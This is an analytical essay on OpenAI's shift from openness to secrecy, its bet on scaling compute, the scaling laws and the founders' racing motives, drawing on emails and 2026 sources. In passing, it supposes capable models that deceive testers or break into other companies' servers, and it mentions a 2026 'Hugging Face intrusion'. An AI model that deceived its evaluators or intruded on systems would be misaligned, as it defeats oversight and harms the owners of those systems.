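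Karpathy's argument has two weaknesses. He recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his employer, so he was not a neutral adviser. He also considered what Google gained from OpenAI's openness but left out what OpenAI gained from Google's. A small laboratory may learn more from other laboratories' published research than it gives away by publishing its own. Earlier that day he had sent Musk figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, far more than any university. Google researchers had also invented and published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for every GPT model.

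Brockman replied to Musk the same day with a plan for expansion. He wanted researchers to see OpenAI as an organization that "keeps the other actors honest and open via leading by example". In the same email he explained OpenAI's modest showing at the conference by saying, "We don't encourage paper writing". A laboratory can also be open by publishing code and blog posts, but Brockman evidently cared more about OpenAI's reputation for openness than about its number of papers.

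OpenAI published its Charter about ten weeks later. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research for the time being but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It did not mention competition, although its leaders knew of a competitive reason for publishing less from Karpathy's email, which Musk had forwarded to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February. This omission is some of the best support for the critics' claim about secrecy, but it isn't proof, because nothing in Brockman's reply shows that he accepted Karpathy's view of openness. In the same sentence of the Charter, OpenAI also promised that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important as ordinary publication declined, and critics can hold it to that.

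### Hao's 2019 visit

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 for MIT Technology Review. Brockman told her that the company had never been so transparent with anyone. She later learned that Clark had warned employees not to speak with her outside approved conversations, and that a security guard had received her photograph in case she came back without permission.

Her profile appeared in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes her finding of a mismatch between what OpenAI "publicly espouses" and "how it operates behind closed doors". Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020) quotes her as writing that employees' accounts suggested OpenAI was "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees".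 Giving a guard a reporter's photograph may protect a company's image or plans, but it does very little to prevent misuse of a language model.

Hao also reports a saying that the secret of OpenAI's technology, which was scale, could fit "on a grain of rice". Such a simple secret is hard to protect, because a competitor with enough computers needs only a hint that larger models are working. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to be discreet even about its general research directions. Fear of a race could also be a reason for this discretion.

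After the profile came out, Altman sent employees a memo, which Hao later obtained. He conceded that she had fairly identified a gap between OpenAI's image and its reality. In her account, he proposed to close it by changing the company's public message rather than its practices. He defended the greater confidentiality as part of adapting to the mission and called the leak of internal documents the most serious issue. He also saw an opportunity to present OpenAI's upcoming commercial service as a form of openness.

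### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API to selected customers in June 2020. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software use another's. A customer sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and return its output, so the weights never leave OpenAI. But at this stage OpenAI was still sharing much of the science. Its research paper on GPT-3 had given the model's size and described its data and training.

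OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing their weights. The income would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organizations could run them anyway. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, which would be impossible once the weights were published.

OpenAI listed income first among its three reasons, so it was not hiding a commercial decision behind a safety argument. The other two reasons partly weaken each other. If only large organizations could run GPT-3, few people could have misused the weights. A government running a propaganda campaign could still have afforded to run the model, but small-time spammers probably could not.

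Control over access was nevertheless a real safety measure. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it could go live, and banned uses such as spam, harassment and astroturfing. In comments to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. They may have moved to another model, but OpenAI had at least been able to detect and stop their use of its models.

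OpenAI did not claim that this control had prevented a catastrophe. In the same comments, it cited a study that found "no significant marginal risk" from GPT-4 in the creation of biological threats, and said that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". So a year after GPT-4's release, its safety case for keeping weights private was based on ordinary misuse and on what later models might do.

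OpenAI could also use openness against competitors. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman wrote to the board that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability, a company known for its open image generator, or somebody else did. He explained that such a release discourages others from publishing similar models and "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (trial record, quoted in Willison 2026).

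Altman was considering giving away a model about as capable as the one OpenAI had declined to give away in 2020, and he expected doing so to strengthen OpenAI's position. The remark about funding is most naturally read as being about keeping out competitors. A defender could still say that an open model of this kind was coming anyway, so OpenAI would have added little danger, and that having fewer developers might make the field safer.

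### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marks the end of the earlier practice. It gave no details of GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". An accompanying document, called a system card, did describe the risks OpenAI had found.

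OpenAI also shared one scientific result at length. It had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI argued that predicting a model's abilities before training it is important for safety. But its graph showed each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the prediction was accurate without learning how much compute GPT-4 had used.

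Outside researchers had to guess how GPT-4 was built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a survey of language models for security specialists, used the published curve and known scaling laws to estimate that a single model of the size being considered would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. That was twenty times the largest dataset then reported. The survey suggested that GPT-4 was instead a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for any given word.

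Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), Fortune's AI editor, that the main reason OpenAI had published so little was "simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become a reason as models grew more capable of harm. He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Sutskever had made the safety argument for secrecy in 2016, but now said that it did not yet explain most of the secrecy. He also treated safety and competition as separate reasons, so he was not assuming that whatever helped OpenAI win was safe.

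When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever told Vincent, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be unbelievably powerful, open-sourcing it was a bad idea. His admission of error is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, in which he already expected OpenAI to become less open. A year after the interview, OpenAI quoted that email as evidence that it had always planned to. Perhaps Sutskever meant that the founders had been wrong about how long openness would make sense, but the two accounts give different impressions of what early recruits and donors were supporting.

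The risk of lawsuits was another possible reason for OpenAI's secrecy. Much of the text that language models learn from is under copyright, and in 2023 artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. When Vincent asked whether this was why OpenAI kept its data private, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. A company facing legal risk would have good reason to keep quiet, but his silence does not establish that this risk drove OpenAI's decision.

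### Open weights again

In 2023 Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". OpenAI instead moved toward open-sourcing. In early 2025 Altman told Reddit users, in a reply Willison reproduces, that he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

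At the end of March he announced that OpenAI would release its first open language model since GPT-2. Fortune (2025) linked the reversal to competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open models had become popular that winter. In August OpenAI released the weights, but not the training data, under a licence that let anyone use and modify the models.

Competition therefore pushed OpenAI towards secrecy in 2023 and towards openness in 2025. The change does not show that its earlier safety concerns were false, because releasing a capable model adds less danger once other developers have published theirs. In his 2026 principles, Altman called the worries about GPT-2's weights overblown in hindsight, according to The Decoder, though he credited them with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually. But if safety had been the main reason for keeping weights private, OpenAI would probably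 have explained the reversal mostly by citing new evidence about harm, whereas Altman's remark about history concerned strategy.

### Who could use each secret

Since OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding a whole list of facts, it helps to ask who could have used each one.

| Withheld about GPT-4 | Someone who wants to misuse AI | A rival developer | A critic or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very useful: could run the model unmonitored and strip out its safeguards | Very useful: a free copy of the product | Useful for studying how the model works |
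| Size and architecture | Almost useless without the means to train a model | Very useful: shows which design worked, and at what size | Some use in estimating running costs and energy |
| Hardware and training compute | Almost useless | Very useful: shows what catching up would cost | Useful for estimating emissions and deciding which models need oversight |
| Training data | Slightly useful for planting or extracting text | Very useful: saves costly trial and error | Very useful for checking copyright, bias and test results |
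| Training method | Useful mainly to a government with large computers | Very useful | Some use in judging whether the safety training works |

Of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, only the weights would have greatly helped an ordinary fraudster or propagandist. Someone writing phishing emails needs the model's output, which OpenAI was already selling, and gains little from knowing its size. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to keep the weights private, but a poor reason to keep the size secret.

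The amount of training data is an especially clear case. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that grades developers on disclosure, requires this figure to only one significant digit. In May 2024 it gave GPT-4 zero on that item. Such a rough number would have been no use to a criminal but would have helped a competitor plan a training run.

Sutskever's hard-takeoff argument does apply to the training method, and to some extent to size and data, because those facts could help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. But only rival companies and governments have the enormous computers needed to use them that way. Both safety and competition therefore gave OpenAI a reason to hide the same facts from the same people. The best evidence of its motive for hiding these facts is Sutskever's own statement that competition mattered more.

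The secrecy made it harder for critics and researchers to evaluate GPT-4. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow, and that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what data it had learned from. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known collection of test questions, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and it left those results out. Without the training data, outsiders could not check the other tests for the same problem. Sutskever agreed that wider study of the models would be good, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access to its systems, but using a model is much less informative than seeing its data.

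A company can keep a fact from the public and still show it to a regulator. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good but did not want individual companies making such decisions alone. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. Such confidential disclosure would satisfy a developer worried only about misuse, but one worried about rivals or lawsuits would have more reason to resist it, since confidential information can leak or end up in court.

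OpenAI has since accepted some public disclosure. In its 2026 policy agenda, it supports state laws that emphasize public reporting of catastrophic-risk tests and safety incidents, along with whistleblower protections. Such reports can show the public what a model can do and what has gone wrong without showing competitors how to build it.

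## Why OpenAI bet on scale

Model size had been central to OpenAI's strategy for years before the company refused to disclose it in 2023. The founders did not believe in size at first, but they changed their minds over about a year and a half, and their emails record why.

Whether anyone should build larger models depends on the dangers, the harm to other people and the alternatives, so experiments on whether larger models work better cannot settle that question. ChatGPT's success therefore does not refute someone who accepts that scaling worked but thinks OpenAI should never have done it.

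### The change of mind in 2016 and 2017

In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders he was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to figure out "concepts", which did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. Programs also needed to learn from unlabelled data, carry knowledge from one task to another and keep learning over time, and they were still doing "pretty badly with language". He thought nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and he believed ideas came from top people. He considered massive computer clusters well worth getting but said they "play a less important role". He could not tell whether slow computers were also part of the problem.

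OpenAI was looking for computers anyway, and a steep discount made more of them attractive even without a theory of scaling. That September, Altman sent Musk proposed terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of compute for $10 million, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

By June 2017 Sutskever had a theory. OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, starting with a simpler version for one player on each side. On 12 June he wrote to Musk and Brockman that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". His reasoning, in an email that OpenAI later published, went as follows:

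1. A laboratory can use compute to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly.
2. In the past, a large cluster helped only with running many experiments. This was a small advantage, so a university could compete with Google.
3. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, making it a hundred times bigger without taking longer.
4. A competitive laboratory therefore needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

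He had seen this firsthand with Dota. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and adding more made the program play better. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, within one or two months. Musk answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was "not a constraint".

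A month later Sutskever turned this into a plan for the company. He argued that neural networks, one of the earliest ideas in AI, had always been the right approach and had only lacked modern hardware. Breakthroughs, he said, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers struggle to keep longer experiments in their heads, and when experiments take less time they use a bigger model, so hardware speed limits what they can discover. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

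He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He expected spending to grow exponentially but thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

Sutskever wrote that several key ideas were still missing, including how to make a system curious and how to make it reason about causes, but he now expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware. On 11 August the program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one game, and Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event."

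These arguments hardly rely on danger. The June email does not mention it. In July Sutskever described OpenAI's business as building "safe AGI" and saw a chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", but the rest of his reasoning does not depend on existential risk. One item on his list was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to a new chip. That goal looks different beside his email of January 2016, in which he feared an unscrupulous developer with an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

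The emails do not mention danger, but this is only moderate evidence because Musk already feared AI and did not need reminding. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish, at a time when it wanted to show that it had needed a lot of money for computers.

Sutskever's confidence also does not show that he had good grounds for it. In the same July email he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by July 2020. He also promised that OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network) by the end of August, but it did not.

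### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI made its case about compute publicly in May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute*. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace for computer chips, would have given less than tenfold growth. They thought the trend might continue for some years and that people should prepare for much more capable systems.

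The analysis showed that leading laboratories were using far more compute. It could not show how much of their progress came from the compute, because they were also improving their methods. A better test would keep the method fixed and vary the size.

OpenAI's language models came closer to that test. GPT-1, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters, learned from several thousand unpublished books, and needed further training for each task. GPT-2 had a very similar design but more than ten times as many parameters, and it could attempt some tasks without further training. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. But OpenAI also changed the training data each time, so comparing generations does not isolate the effect of size.

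Comparing different sizes of GPT-3 is more informative, because OpenAI trained them all on the same collection of text. *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on testing language models, gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%. Anyone who had tested only the smaller versions would have concluded that this kind of model could not do the exam.

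### What the scaling laws predicted

OpenAI had a more general result by January 2020, four months before it introduced GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had trained a wide range of models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. The shape of the network barely mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed

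L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. This formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curve must eventually flatten out.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts real text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many such predictions. A lower loss means the model gave more probability to what came next.

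The formula can be applied to the step from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion:

L(175 billion) / L(1.5 billion) = (1.5 / 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

So the formula predicts that the loss falls by about 30%, from about 2.30 to 1.60, as long as nothing else, such as a shortage of data, limits the larger model. With 117 times as many parameters, the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) doubles from about 10% to 20%. Each doubling of the model's size cuts the loss by only about 5%.

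Kaplan and colleagues had measured no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 depended on extrapolating their trend more than a hundredfold. They had no theory to guarantee that it would continue, but OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 paper that it had held for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. The reason for the trend is still unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

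This sequence supports the defenders' account of scaling as a bet on experiments. OpenAI made a numerical prediction, spent money on it and could have been wrong. The introduction to the scaling-law paper gives scientific reasons for the research and does not mention catastrophe, even though Amodei guided the project and had worried about superintelligence since at least 2013.

#### What Chinchilla corrected

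Kaplan and colleagues also advised how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, their results implied a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much data. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, using about the same compute. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the older way of dividing compute between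 model size and data the one real mistake in how researchers had set up these models.

The main claim, that more compute produces better models, still held after the correction. But the correction showed that OpenAI had overestimated the importance of model size. This mistake was expensive because a model with too many parameters also costs more to run every time someone uses it.

### Safety arguments for larger models

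By 2020 OpenAI had good technical reasons to expect larger models to work. It needed other reasons to argue that it should build them, and some of those were about safety.

One reason is that researchers cannot study dangerous models without having them. A small model cannot deceive a tester or break into another company's server, so nobody can use it to learn how to prevent such things. OpenAI learned something about its models from the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 that it could not have learned from GPT-2.

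This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to capable models. It is a weaker reason to train the world's most capable model, because researchers could spend years studying existing ones, as in Irving's proposal for a laboratory that stops training and moves its staff to alignment. The argument would also justify training ever more dangerous models, since each would have new dangers to study. Safety research can also speed up AI development. In 2017, partly for safety reasons, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI from people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of that method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users.

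#### The overhang argument

Altman made a different argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. He thought it safer to build AGI sooner and have it improve slowly than to build it later and have it improve suddenly. One of his reasons was "compute overhang", meaning available hardware that nobody has yet used to train a more powerful model. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, whoever starts again can make a large jump at once.

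Suppose the amount of compute a laboratory can afford for its largest training run doubles every year. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so a laboratory that trains a new model each year lowers its loss by about 3.4% each time. One that waits four years and then uses sixteen times the compute lowers it by about 13% at once. Training every year gives people four chances to notice a problem and respond, rather than one.

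The example assumes that hardware improves at the same rate whether or not anyone trains large models, but AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and their orders pay for new factories. A year after the post, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Chips in constant use are not an overhang, but the more of them there are, the bigger the jump after any future pause. A company that keeps buying hardware therefore strengthens its own argument against stopping.

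The argument also leaves out what people might do with the time. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained by waiting. Developers might also lift their limits gradually or never, in which case there would be no jump. Waiting four years could be worth a larger jump at the end if people used the time for successful alignment research, but not if they did nothing with it.

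In the same post, Altman wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, so he did not claim that faster was always safer. But he published the overhang argument after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when OpenAI had been scaling for more than five years. The argument may have made the strategy easier to defend in 2023, but it is poor evidence of why OpenAI chose that strategy in 2017. The worry behind it is older. Sutskever wrote about a sudden takeoff in January 2016, but the conclusion he drew was about publishing, not about building larger models.

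### Whether OpenAI had alternatives

Hao argues that scaling was a choice and that AI could have developed differently. She has pointed to specialized systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to research on getting better results from less data and compute.

Better data and training methods could reduce the compute needed to train a model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest compute budget they tested, the newer data increased compute efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. The Chinese company DeepSeek made good use of such gains under American export controls. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final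 training run of DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million GPU hours, on chips less powerful than the best available.

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It then estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after a model's initial training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that waited two years could match a result with one thirty-sixth of the compute, but OpenAI was unwilling to wait because it thought it needed to be first.

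However, these gains are harder to separate from scale than they look, because many improvements help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. The transformer is a real example. Its advantage over the designs it replaced grows with size, and Epoch AI puts it at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. A laboratory that had stayed small might have tested and rejected some of the period's best ideas. Patel and Han's experiment may also have underestimated the value of better recipes, because GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as their largest runs.

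So Hao is right that more efficient methods existed, but OpenAI could not have relied on them without scaling up at least somewhat. AlphaFold, a different kind of alternative, was hugely useful to biologists, but it cannot write a letter or a computer program, so a company determined to build AGI would not regard it as a substitute. Hao could answer that nobody had to pursue AGI, but that is a disagreement about what AI should be for, which evidence about scaling cannot resolve.

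### How the bet had turned out by late 2026

Larger models did become much more capable. One measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete in half its attempts, based on how long those tasks take people. By Epoch AI's figures, this length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and another 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Sutskever had expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem by 2020.

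In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, argued that this simple process is the main source of a model's intelligence and that most other techniques merely harness it. He reported each model's loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The main figures, given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability given to the next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

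Small changes in loss can therefore accompany enormous changes in ability. As Yudkowsky remarked when he saw the chart, nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. In 2020 the scaling laws gave OpenAI good reason to expect better predictions of text, but much less reason to expect any particular skill, helpful or dangerous.

#### Progress without lower loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two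 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from how its attempts are scored.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning, which also uses a lot of compute, so the gains do not refute the bet on hardware. But they count against the simpler belief that a laboratory only has to make the model bigger.

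#### The acceleration of 2026

Pretraining then began improving faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should produce smaller improvements each year, so it does not explain the acceleration.

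The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 could have come from a burst of better methods, perhaps found with AI's help. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then used two years of accumulated research and hardware all at once. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. If the 2020 exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, and the loss had no floor, the fall would take about 37 times the compute, which is not extraordinary for more than three years of growth. On this view, the total improvement is unsurprising, but OpenAI made most of it in a few months.

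If gw is right, OpenAI accidentally created a small overhang, and progress jumped when it ended. This would support Altman's description of how an overhang works, but it wouldn't show that a deliberate pause would be a mistake. However, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small sample of text. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against their training compute, which OpenAI did not disclose.

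#### What two authors of the scaling laws now think

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 research, are now at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many with far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures.

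These are still large models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and a run just below Anthropic's figure would take some 300 times as many. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale", while Kaplan takes the opposite view and attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. The two views are easier to reconcile if compute for a single training run is separated from compute for research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need large clusters to discover better algorithms and to check that they work at full size.

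This is close to Sutskever's view in July 2017, when he wrote that key ideas were missing and that researchers with enough hardware would find them. His version of the bet has held up better than the 2020 paper's advice to spend most new compute on larger models. It also weakens Hao's contrast between scale and better methods, because OpenAI wanted hardware partly to look for better methods.

OpenAI is now using the loss curve to argue for limits. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and he proposes that developers agree not to pass certain levels until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms, which someone could steal or a company that broke the agreement could use all at once. Later stages of training would also continue.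 Ivanov finds in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

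## Whether fear of catastrophe started a race

On 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

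Altman did not say why AI was unstoppable or what Google would do wrong with it. He promised to obey all regulation and support it aggressively. But in June, when he and Musk were discussing a public letter about regulation, Altman thought they should start the laboratory before releasing the letter. He may have been right that people would listen more closely to someone building AI, but the two men still put entering the race ahead of asking for rules to govern it.

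### Fear of the machine and fear of its owner

Some people fear a superintelligent machine that nobody can control, while others fear one that obeys its owner perfectly, because the owner might be a tyrant. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential risk too, even if it killed nobody. Someone who fears an uncontrollable machine has little reason to care whether Google or OpenAI builds it, unless one of them is much more careful, and should expect an extra competitor to make everyone hurry. But people worried about Google's power may see a competitor as the only remedy.

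The founders had both fears, but their emails about DeepMind are mostly about power. In November 2015 Musk wanted to call the new lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". Three days later, while discussing salaries with Brockman, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By December he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because its staff felt less urgency.

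Musk offered no evidence in these messages that DeepMind wanted to rule anything. In January 2016, Hassabis sent a warning about OpenAI's openness. Someone looking for a partner in safety might have followed up on it, but the founders discussed whether he was right and kept trying to outdo him.

Brockman and Sutskever eventually feared that Musk, too, could create an AI dictatorship. During the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company, he told them that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September they replied that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason they did not want a company that would allow Musk to do so. Nine minutes later Musk wrote that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a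 firm commitment to stay.

This exchange is good evidence that Brockman and Sutskever were sincere, since they risked losing OpenAI's biggest donor. They also had a personal interest in who ran the company. In the same email they admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years.

#### China

In July 2017 Musk's warning that China would try to obtain OpenAI's work led the founders to a similar conclusion about a different rival. In his reply, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, add a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and then move to a "Government project (when: ??)". Such a project might have ended the contest between American companies, though it could have intensified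 the one between countries. Nobody developed the idea in the emails that have since become public.

Supporters of the race against China said an American lead would let Silicon Valley make the world more liberal. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, Hao says "the opposite has happened", because China has narrowed the gap and Silicon Valley has made the world less liberal. The narrower gap is evidence that racing did not secure the lead, but it is much weaker evidence that American companies drew China into the race. The article that alarmed Musk was about a Chinese plan to lead the field by 2030, and that plan predated GPT-1.

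#### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

Brockman described the other fear most clearly in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". He wanted to put more effort into controlling AI than other institutions did.

The same email is also a plan for rapid growth. Brockman wanted custom chips, a massive data center and 900 employees by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He believed OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. If true, this would have been a strong reason to hurry, but it was far too optimistic. OpenAI was planning to spend heavily on the assumption that it would be the careful competitor.

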